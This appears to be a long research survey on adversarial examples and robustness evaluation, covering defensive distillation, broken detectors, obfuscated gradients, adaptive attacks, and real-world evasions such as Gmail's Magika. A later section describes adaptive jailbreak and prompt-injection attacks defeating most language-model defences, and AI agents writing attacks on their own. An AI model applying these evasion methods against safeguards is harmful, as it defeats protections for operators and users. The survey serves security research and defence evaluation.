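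All these calculations treat every mistake as equally bad. In the invented example, if a mistake on a hostile input is ten times as bad as one on a normal input, the break-even share falls from 14% to 1.6%. Spam filters are closer to the opposite case, since losing an important email is worse than letting an advertisement through. If a mistake on a normal input is five times as bad as one on a hostile input, the share rises to 44%.

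The gain is also the least reliable number in the formula. If a better attack reduces the hardened model's accuracy from 50% to 10%, the break-even share rises to 44%. Other researchers did soon find much stronger attacks on adversarial logit pairing. The gain also shrinks if attackers ignore the limit on δ. If half of them use large changes that always fool both models, the average gain is 25 points and the break-even share is 24%. If all of them do, the gain is zero and no share of hostile inputs justifies the defence.

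### Whether a model that fails this test is insecure

Carlini and colleagues regard robustness to L_p changes as necessary but not sufficient for withstanding realistic attackers. It is necessary if a real attacker could use every input within ε of the starting image, because the attacker could then exploit any error in that range. A model with no errors in that range may still be vulnerable, because the attacker may also be able to use inputs outside it that the model gets wrong.

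Gilmer and colleagues' attacks on Madry and colleagues' MNIST model show the reverse failing. In this case, B contains all changes of up to 0.3 under L_∞, which the model had withstood, and A contains every image that clearly shows the original digit. Changing only the background reduced robust accuracy to 0%, and random lines made the model misclassify an image after a median of 6 queries. Gilmer and colleagues did not expect further progress on the L_∞ test to stop attacks like these.

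The necessity claim can fail if B is not inside A. In the two-pixel spam filter example, this happens if the advertisement is readable only when the second pixel is at least 0.8. Every image labelled "not spam" has a second pixel below 0.75, so no readable advertisement can get through and the filter is secure against this spammer. It still fails the L_p test, because an attacker with an L_∞ limit of 0.08 can move from (0.1, 0.8) to (0.02, 0.72), which the filter labels "not spam" but nobody can read.

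Similarly, with the printed ballots, the L_∞ images that always fooled ResNet-20 on screen never fooled it on paper, so they were outside the dishonest printer's A. Anyone who rejected this classifier for its on-screen score would have rejected one that withstood the printed attacks almost perfectly.

B usually lies inside A for an attacker who only has to preserve a digital file's content. In that case, a low score means the system is vulnerable, at least if the attacker can find the errors with the access and attempts available. A high score is harder to interpret. Raising robust accuracy from 44% to 74% removes many errors from B, but it may not slow an attacker who can also use the rest of A.

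### Reasons to study small changes apart from security

Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for studying defences even when there is no attacker, one of which is to test how a system behaves in the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a tester who tries a million has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and so almost certainly can't tell it from a system that never fails. A deliberate search for failures might distinguish the two. But the search has to cover situations the system could encounter, and fog or dirt is more likely to affect a car's camera than a computed pattern of pixels is.

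The other reason is to compare machines with people. A model can beat people on ordinary images and still do worse than random guessing after a change that people barely notice, so it must be using the image differently. Robust accuracy measures some of this difference that test error misses. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would get only about 90% of the attacked images right, which complicates the comparison.

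Small changes are also easier to test. Measuring accuracy requires correct labels, which people normally have to supply. If a change is small enough, a researcher can assume that the altered image has the same label as the original and can test a model on millions of new images without anyone labelling them. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose L_p changes in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions trained models directly on the L_p measure, and the benefit did not seem to carry over.

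Gilmer and colleagues would like researchers to present most work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning in general, where an error is worth removing no matter who finds it. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that such basic research may later prove useful for security.

### Other ways to measure robustness

Some proposals keep the L_p rules but report more than one number. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) plots two curves for each defence, one showing how accuracy changes with perturbation size and the other showing how it changes with the attacker's effort. It also criticises an earlier testing platform, DeepSec, for reporting robustness as an average. An attacker with several methods will use the one that works best, so the lowest result matters more than the mean.

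Gilmer and colleagues suggest a different kind of test, based on families of changes that preserve content, such as rotations, added lines or altered backgrounds. The developer trains the model without some of these families, and the tester then measures its error on them. This imitates an attacker who does something the developer did not expect. Because the tester applies the changes at random, a later researcher can't overturn the result with a better optimisation search. However, random changes miss rare errors that a determined attacker would find, and Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the test would be enough against an intelligent attacker.

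Gilmer et al. (2018) wanted a formula for how much of an image's content survives a change. The best measures of similarity they knew of relied on deep neural networks, which an attacker can fool in the same way as the model under test.

A tester can also hold back whole types of attack. The simplest version is to take a model trained against one L_p norm and attack it under others. *Auto-ART* (2026) did this with ten models from RobustBench and reports an average worst-case gap between norms of 23.5 percentage points. So a model's place in the ranking is a fairly poor guide to how it will do even against another kind of small change. All of these attacks are still much more restricted than the ones Gilmer and colleagues describe.

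The most ambitious alternative was the bird-or-bicycle contest, which let attackers use any unambiguous picture of a bird or a bicycle. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) explained that the contest would begin with a warm-up against fixed attacks, with prizes to follow once somebody had conclusively beaten those attacks. The warm-up attacks were a search over rotations and shifts, an L_∞ attack and an L_2 attack. The table gives the accuracy of three entries when each could decline to answer on 20% of the images.

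| Entry | Rotations and shifts | L_∞ attack | L_2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li, January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The December 2019 entry should have led to the full contest. The project page of Brown and colleagues still lists the entry as under review by the organisers and the full contest as in preparation, with no results from a prize phase. The contest therefore never produced a figure for robustness to unrestricted inputs.

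A perfect score in the warm-up does not show that a model is robust. Brown and colleagues had already shown that a few lines of code could stop both the L_∞ and the L_2 attack without improving the model. The code adds random noise to each image and reports only "yes" or "no" for each label instead of a score. The noise keeps moving the decision boundary, so the L_2 attack cannot follow it, and without scores the L_∞ attack has no gradient to estimate. They did not suggest that the leading entries worked this way, but they expected many defences to work against these particular attacks and fail against others.

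A later contest, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), did use human judges. Entrants submitted programs that altered images, and in the final stage people scored the altered images on whether they kept their meaning and how good they looked. Only attackers competed, so the contest ranked attacks but not defences.

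## What the attacker knows and who moves first

Robust accuracy also depends on whether the researcher chose the attack before or after seeing the defence. Many defences did very well against existing attacks but failed as soon as somebody designed an attack against them specifically.

### Why the order decides the result

An attacker who moves first chooses a procedure for producing inputs. If the procedure does not depend on the defender's model, the inputs come from a fixed distribution. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender can then collect samples and train a model to recognise them, as with any other category of image. An attacker who moves second runs the procedure on the defender's finished model. The inputs then change whenever the model changes, so the defender has no fixed distribution to learn.

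In the two-pixel example, Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0 stops where the two labels tie, so all its images have g = 0. A defender who knows this can reject every image with g between −0.1 and 0.1. This check catches all the attacker's images, and about 5% of ordinary ones if those are spread uniformly over the square. But an attacker who learns of the check can set κ just above 0.1. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the attacker then has to move the image by 0.12 instead of 0.1, and the check catches none of the attacker's images. If the defender widens the band, the attacker can raise κ again.

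Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli call a defence reactive if it responds to attacks that already exist, and proactive if it has to anticipate attacks that nobody has made yet. A reactive defence can be useful. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter designed to cope with the deliberate misspellings spammers were using at the time, although a determined spammer could still have beaten it. The problem arises when researchers test a defence only against existing attacks and then describe it as proactive.

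### Defensive distillation

Distillation was originally a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. The small network learns from the large one's output probabilities, called soft labels, which might describe a handwritten digit as 80% a "7" and 20% a "1". The defensive version uses two networks of the same size and adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax:

softmax(z, T)_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T),

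where z is the list of logits. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 4 and 2 give 88% and 12% at T = 1, but 50.5% and 49.5% at T = 100. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its soft labels.
3. Train a second network on the soft labels, still at that temperature.
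4. Use the second network at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues, who proposed the defence, hoped that soft labels would stop the second network from fitting its training images too closely, and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. In their tests on MNIST, the success rate of their JSMA attack fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner found that distilled networks still had adversarial examples, but the older attacks could no longer find them. During training the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At T = 1 the logits are no longer divided. Logits of 4 and 2 become roughly 400 and 200, and the second label's probability is about 10^−87, which a computer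 using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient of the probability also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in.

A version of JSMA that uses logits instead of probabilities avoids the vanishing gradient but still fails. It treats all changes in logits as equally important, so it will not alter a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if this also raises the logit of a very unlikely label by 15. Distillation enlarges the logits, which makes this flaw worse. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the fast gradient sign method kept failing even after they restored its gradient.

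In July 2016, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made JSMA work against distilled networks by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient and making two other minor changes. The attack's success rate rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with changes to about 36 pixels per image.

The attacks in their longer paper needed no changes, because they optimise a difference of logits and never use the softmax. They succeeded on every image under all three norms. The table gives the mean distance between the original and adversarial images when the target is a randomly chosen wrong label.

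| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L_2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L_∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L_2 and L_∞ distances rose by about 80%. But an L_∞ change of 0.023 is only about six brightness steps out of 255, and a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks to 0.5% stopped none of theirs.

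Carlini and Wagner also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST, with values of T from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. The mean distance found by the L_2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). If a higher temperature had made the network more robust, that distance should have grown.

Finally, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with adversarial examples made for an ordinary network. They raised κ to make that network more confident in the wrong label, then tested the examples on a second network. When the second network was also ordinary, nearly all the examples fooled it once κ reached about 20. Fooling a distilled network took a higher κ, but all the examples succeeded at κ = 40. Since the examples did not depend on the distilled network, an attacker could have made them before the defender trained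 it. Carlini and Wagner recommend this transfer test for every new defence because it works even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

### Ten ways to detect an attack

Because altered images were so hard to label correctly, several teams tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector and attacks the undefended network. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows all of these details.

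The zero-knowledge attacker in effect moves first. Even so, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors believed, because Carlini and Wagner's attack was stronger than the ones used in the original tests. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The table shows three of the detectors on MNIST, where fooling an undefended network took a mean L_2 change of 2.05.

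| Defence | Zero-knowledge attacks stopped | Mean L_2 change with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Train the network to give altered images a label of their own | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Blur the image before classifying it | 80% | 2.05 |
| Switch off random parts of the network and see whether the answer changes | 75% | 3.68 |

The defence that stopped 98.5% of zero-knowledge attacks failed on every image when Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly. They treated its extra label as one more wrong answer to avoid. Blurring was no harder to attack, because an attacker can treat it as another layer of the network.

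Carlini and Wagner attacked the random defence twice, and considered it the only one of the ten not completely broken. In the first attack, they combined the classifier and the detector in a single objective, and the detector still caught 60% of their images. A researcher who had stopped there would have reported a fairly good defence. But the objective depended on probabilities, which vary so much that no value of the constant c suited it. When they based the objective on logits instead, the success rate rose to 98%. On CIFAR-10, the defence made the attacker's changes about five times larger, but they were still too small to see.

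Keeping the defence's parameters secret did not help much. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the randomised defence on different images and attacked the copy. On MNIST, 90% of the resulting images also fooled the original, and 98% did when Carlini and Wagner allowed changes about 15% larger.

Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented this exchange. Carlini and Wagner showed that the detectors fail as proactive defences, but did not discuss whether they might be useful as reactive ones. The 98.5% figure may be correct for a game in which the attacker has already committed to an attack. Still, six of the ten detectors were disappointing in that game too, so clearer rules could have saved at most four.

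### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 researchers commonly tested their defences with strong gradient-based attacks, and many of the new defences seemed to survive them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that had been accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the errors. They describe three ways this happens:

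- Some step in the calculation has jumps in it, so the gradient is zero, undefined or wrong.
- The defence alters the image or the network at random, so one calculation of the gradient describes only one random draw.
- The input goes through a very long chain of calculations, along which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

Rounding is a simple case of a step with jumps. Suppose the defender of the two-pixel classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the image. A tiny change to (0.5, 0.5) now has no effect on g, so the gradient is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow. Yet if the attacker darkens both pixels to just under 0.45, they round to 0.4, g becomes −0.2 and the label changes. The nearest error is now at an L_2 distance of about 0.071, compared with 0.1 before, so the defence has brought it closer while hiding it from attacks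 that follow the gradient.

Athalye and colleagues had a workaround for each cause. They replaced the jumpy step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, averaged the gradient over many random draws, or rewrote the problem to avoid the long chain. They kept to the limits each defence's inventors had set, and completely circumvented six of the seven defences. Their attack on the remaining defence worked on 45% of images. The table shows accuracy under attack for four of the seven.

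| Defence | As first reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser coding of pixel values, with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches and similar methods (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more typical ones (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |

The researchers who proposed random resizing had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Adding the coarser coding to Madry and colleagues' adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from 47% to 30%, because the network had trained against an attack that the coding weakened. The two defences that achieved their claimed accuracy both used adversarial training, although the claim for one was only about 16%, at half the usual limit.

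These failures came from bad measurement, not from confusion about who moves first. The inventors had accepted that the attacker knows the model and moves second, and many had tried to attack their own defences.

### What Gilmer and colleagues make of the failures

Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown to be weaker than reported. The total matches the sum of the ten detectors, the seven ICLR defences and defensive distillation. Gilmer and colleagues blame the measure all these papers relied on. The defences had exploited the limits of particular search methods without reducing the set of inputs that would work for an attacker.

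They call one symptom of this hardness inversion, where a defence appears more robust against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The appearance must be wrong, because a stronger attacker can do anything a weaker one can. A white-box attacker can ignore the parameters and use a black-box method, and an attacker who accepts any wrong label can aim for a particular one. The coarser coding of pixel values showed this symptom. Its inventors reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack and 67% on images transferred from another network. A white-box attacker could have submitted those same images, so the true white-box accuracy was at most 67%.

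Robust accuracy may well be lower than that, because the two attacks need not fool the same images. Suppose that out of 100 images, the white-box attack fools 20 and the transferred examples fool 33, with 8 images in both groups. An attacker who uses both methods fools 45 images, so robust accuracy is 55%.

Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs of the same kind: random guessing finds errors that a gradient-based search misses, a many-step attack does no better than a one-step attack, raising ε does not help the attacker, or an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change. Gilmer and colleagues consider checks for these signs useful but probably not enough, since an evaluation can pass them all and still miss errors.

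Exact measurement would settle the matter, but the problem is NP-hard. A researcher can easily check a proposed adversarial example by running the network on it, but ruling out every possible one is much harder. A typical network contains many units that are either on or off for a given image. As long as none of them switches, the logits are as simple as in the two-pixel example, and the closest error is easy to calculate. But 300 such units can have up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, and the closest error could be in any of them. For this reason, Gilmer and colleagues do not expect the cycle of published and broken defences to end, and they trust tests on held-out kinds of change more than searches for the worst case.

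### How far the two traditions agree

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing defences. The team included Papernot, the lead inventor of defensive distillation. Like Gilmer and colleagues a year earlier, they ask papers that propose a defence to state a threat model. If a paper claims to improve security, its threat model should describe a real attacker.

They add Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography dating from 1883, which says that the defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out from the system's outputs. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input are acceptable if the attacker knows how the defender draws them. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second condition, because an attacker who can predict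 the normal output can subtract it to find the vector.

The guidelines also require adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues define these as attacks built after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender changes the defence, someone must design a new attack. Running well-known attacks with their usual settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defences. Carlini and colleagues want researchers to do their best to break their own defence, and to find out why any attack fails. They also suggest checks such as doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves, and trying any new attack on a defence known to be broken.

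The guidelines warn readers not to follow the checklist blindly, since a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences do not. According to the guidelines, there is also no justification for studying a zero-knowledge attacker. Carlini and Wagner included one in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against such an attacker. In the guidelines, they regret not making this explicit and discourage others from citing the 2017 paper to support such tests.

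Gilmer and colleagues are less willing to assume that the attacker knows everything. They think it may be reasonable to allow an attacker only a few queries in some cases, such as when a social media site may ban a user at the first forbidden upload. They quote Ling Huang and colleagues' warning that a threat model may be too pessimistic if it gives the attacker unrealistic knowledge. They also worry that research on all-knowing attackers will crowd out defences against simple ones, who know nothing about machine learning and try whatever is easiest. Athalye and colleagues, by contrast, write that any compelling threat model should at least let the attacker submit queries and know the network's design and training method.

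The transfer results support Athalye and colleagues here. An attacker who can train a similar model privately can practise on it as much as they like and may then need only one upload. But the attacker has to know roughly what to imitate and be willing to do the work, and neither side's experiments show how many real attackers would meet both conditions.

A defender can limit what the attacker sees and still assume that the attacker knows the design. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence against attackers who can only submit inputs and read the scores. The defence distorts the scores in a consistent direction, so averaging many of them does not remove the distortion. Under the more successful of two adaptive attacks, it did better than two earlier defences of this type. This is a sensible kind of test for a limited attacker, though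 it included only two attacks.

### Adaptive testing after 2019

Researchers took the advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from leading conferences, and most proved no more robust than an undefended model.

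The inventors had usually attacked their own defences in the wrong way. Some reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others chose an objective that did not match the attack's goal, so even optimising it perfectly might not have made the model err. Their attacks also tended to be too complicated, and Tramèr and colleagues did better with simpler ones built from well-known techniques. All but one of the teams confirmed that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

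Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result does not show that every defence of the period would have failed. Inventors want their defence to work, which makes them not the ideal people to attack it, and the result does show that a paper's claim to have tried adaptive attacks was weak evidence for its defence.

Defences with a mathematical proof avoid this problem but have others. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the leading method requires a lot of computation and typically guarantees safety only against changes so small that even some invisible ones fall outside the guarantee. It concludes that no current defence is provable, robust in practice and able to run on large systems all at once.

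Researchers in neighbouring fields have repeated the old mistakes. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images. These defences alter the gradients that the attacks use, but their inventors tested them with attacks that did not adapt to them, which made the defences look more private than they were. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for language models that look up documents before answering. The paper publishes the defence's detectors and thresholds in full, and reading these is enough for an attacker to get through.

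In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind on language models. They studied twelve defences against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, in which somebody else's text takes control of the model. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The researchers used a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, so a casual attacker would succeed less often. They consider adaptive testing of language models worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier, because researchers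 so often reuse a fixed list of old attacks.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study that bypassed all eight prompt-injection defences it tested. The paper also finds that adaptive tests of defences for web agents, which browse and act on a user's behalf, are still limited in scope.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) presents one defence that did hold, a system with a proven guarantee that an attacker's text cannot authorise an action. None of twelve adaptive attempts succeeded, including some by an attacker with full inside knowledge. Twelve failures are weak evidence on their own, since an attack that works 20% of the time fails twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. The proof is better evidence, and its guarantee about what the system may do holds even when the model makes mistakes.

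### Attacks designed by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own attack. That is still true of any fixed program, but AI agents can write a new attack for each defence and revise it when it fails.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave agents two sets of image defences to break, one written as exercises and one from real research. In the March 2025 version of the study, one agent broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defences, while another with a stronger model broke 54% and 21%. In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) combined several agents and broke 87% and 37%. The real defences were evidently much harder to break, perhaps because research code is messier than an exercise. But the agents still broke more than a third of them without a human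 expert designing the attack, and the models available in late 2026 are far more capable.

Agents can also improve the general methods that adaptive attacks start from. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents designed new algorithms for attacking language models, which outperformed more than 30 existing algorithms. It proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence. That would at least make it harder for inventors to test their own defences too weakly. An attacker can still run newer agents after a defender has tested and released a model.

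## How attackers of deployed systems behave

Gilmer and colleagues based their argument on scenarios they devised. Later researchers used logs, surveys and incident reports to check Gilmer and colleagues' premise that real attackers prefer easy and often conspicuous methods to computed perturbations.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then asked a security company for the logs of its phishing detector. Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords, and this detector runs several image classifiers on a screenshot to recognise logos, layouts and login forms.

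In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 screenshots and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. They discarded the others as merely unlike the training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

The tricks in the 100 pages were simple. The phishers restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used such methods against text recognition software for decades. A victim could see most of these changes, but the phisher only needs somebody to type in a password.

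Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that any of these phishers used gradients, but only the phishers could confirm this. In their 2023 slides, they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

Another weakness of the sample is that it includes only pages the detector was unsure about. An attacker who raises κ in Carlini and Wagner's method can make a classifier confident in the wrong answer, and the analysts would never have seen such a page. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reuses the 100 pages, describes the whole group of over 9,000 as having evaded the detector, although the detector had flagged them for review. The logs are good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weak evidence about the most successful attacks.

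### More than one classifier to fool

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, also describe how Facebook fights spam. An attacker has to get past four layers:

1. The first looks for automated activity, which stops anyone who sends the system one query after another.
2. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast.
4. The fourth classifies the content itself.

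Researchers typically attack only the fourth layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may lead to a ban one day and a CAPTCHA the next. Black-box attacks that use the model's score to improve an input would get little useful feedback.

Even when attackers do get scores, they may have better options than optimisation. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same but fooled seven detectors. Each detector returned a probability. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector:

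| Place | Queries | How the team worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people with expert knowledge of web pages, finishing on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Method unpublished |
| 3rd | 608 | One person with similar knowledge, finishing on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winners had planned to train a copy of the detectors and attack that, but gave up because it needed too many queries. The competition rewarded low query counts, and researchers often use these counts to measure how much effort an attack takes. By that measure, the winners' attack would require the least effort, although it probably took far more work than the fourth team's.

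Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, from a 2022 discussion. He argued that for a criminal business, the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no common feature for defenders to recognise, not computing an adversarial example.

### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders can see and do. They recruited respondents between April and July 2023 through social media, online communities and personal contacts. About half had models in production, and about three-quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America.

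Grosse and colleagues found that outsiders could both inspect the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires, in only 4.1% of cases. The figure rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required. The researchers also compared the number of queries that practitioners allow with the number that 11 published black-box attacks need.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
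|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a range of query counts that is rare in practice. The mismatch is real but smaller than it looks in the table, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows an unlimited number. About 24% of the practitioners allow at least 1,000 queries, which is more than half of those who reported allowing any.

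Published query counts may also make attacks look easier than they are. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, studies had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks were less effective against commercial cloud services.

However, 48.1% of the practitioners start from somebody else's model and adapt it. If an attacker can obtain the same starting model, they can build a good substitute without accessing the target. The 4.1% also leaves out employees and anyone who breaks into the company's network.

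### Documented incidents

Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) mentions attacks on production systems at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla within three years, though it does not expect such attacks to become the norm. Whether public accounts like this show that criminals already use these methods depends on who carried out the attacks and why.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023; revised 2025) reviews eight published cases. Most come from ATLAS, a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and the rest are well-known academic attacks. Three cases concern leaked data or copying, and the other five are attempts to make a model err.

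| Target | What happened | Remedy that Raff and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance's malware detector | Outsiders found text that the product trusted and added it to malware | A robust model |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | Outsiders trained a copy from data the filter left in emails, then attacked the copy | None, because other layers still worked |
| Face recognition at a Chinese tax office | Fraudsters animated stolen photographs and obtained $77 million | Registration in person and a cryptographic key, or fingerprints |
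| Face recognition | Academics wore a hat with a printed pattern | Crop out the pattern, or have a person check |
| Speaker verification | Academics played a computed sound while speaking | Accept calls only from registered devices |

Only the tax fraud was committed by criminals. They had no reason to stay close to an original image that the system classified correctly, since they only needed the system to accept a fake face. This supports Gilmer and colleagues' premise, but it is only one case. Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, so their review cannot show how common the simplest methods are.

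### Measures outside the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies can reduce the risk without a robust model. They can require a credit card or a key before anyone submits inputs, add hand-written rules, and retrain often enough that an attack soon stops working. They can also have people check a random sample of predictions to estimate how many inputs are hostile.

Gilmer and colleagues had given examples of the same approach. A phone can notify its owner when it receives a voice command, so that a hidden command doesn't go unnoticed. A face-unlock system can measure depth, so that a thief can't unlock the phone by holding up a picture. Both measures work against large changes to the input as well as small ones. Their drawbacks include extra hardware and annoyed users, and a thief may still get past a depth sensor with a better fake.

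Raff and colleagues support their advice with a break-even calculation much like Goodfellow's. If a model has accuracy A and a share p of its inputs are hostile, a robust replacement may lose at most A × p in accuracy. With 95% accuracy and 1% hostile inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. The calculation favours the robust model because it assumes that model is as accurate on hostile inputs as on ordinary ones, and because it ignores the cost of training, which they put at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of an ordinary model.

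They make an exception for models that attackers can study in full, either because the product runs on customers' own computers, as Cylance's detector does, or because somebody has stolen the model. They also advise governments, banks and companies that supply models to others to take robustness seriously.

The proposed remedies are the researchers' judgements, and nobody tested them on the systems concerned. The advice about layers is particularly open to doubt. Leaving the spam filter alone is reasonable if the other layers work independently of it, but sometimes one layer's output determines what the next one does.

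### Thirteen bytes in Gmail

Gmail's malware scanning had this weakness. After a quick scan for known malware, a neural network called Magika helps identify the file type so that Gmail can send the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF scanner may never check it.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, looked for a case where computing gradients is the sensible choice. Google had published Magika with its parameters, and Gmail was using the same ones, so anyone could mount a white-box attack. Magika also reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the start, middle and end.

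Like Carlini and Wagner's L_0 attack, this attack tries to change as few values as possible. It uses the gradient to find the bytes with the most influence on Magika's output, tries new values for them, keeps the best replacement and repeats. When Nasr and colleagues ignored whether the files still worked, changing five bytes fooled Magika on 90% of 1,130 test files.

They then restricted the attack to bytes that can change without breaking the file, such as comments. Across seven common formats, 13 bytes were enough for a 90% success rate, and with no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded.

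These percentages are for Magika alone. The researchers also tested the whole system, with the Gmail team's permission. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect, altered it to fool both Magika and older file-type tools, and removed ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail would otherwise have sent it to the PDF scanner anyway. Gmail delivered the file to another of their accounts. It still opened as a PDF on Ubuntu 22 Linux, but on other systems the recipient might have to restore the extension first. The test shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked on ordinary victims.

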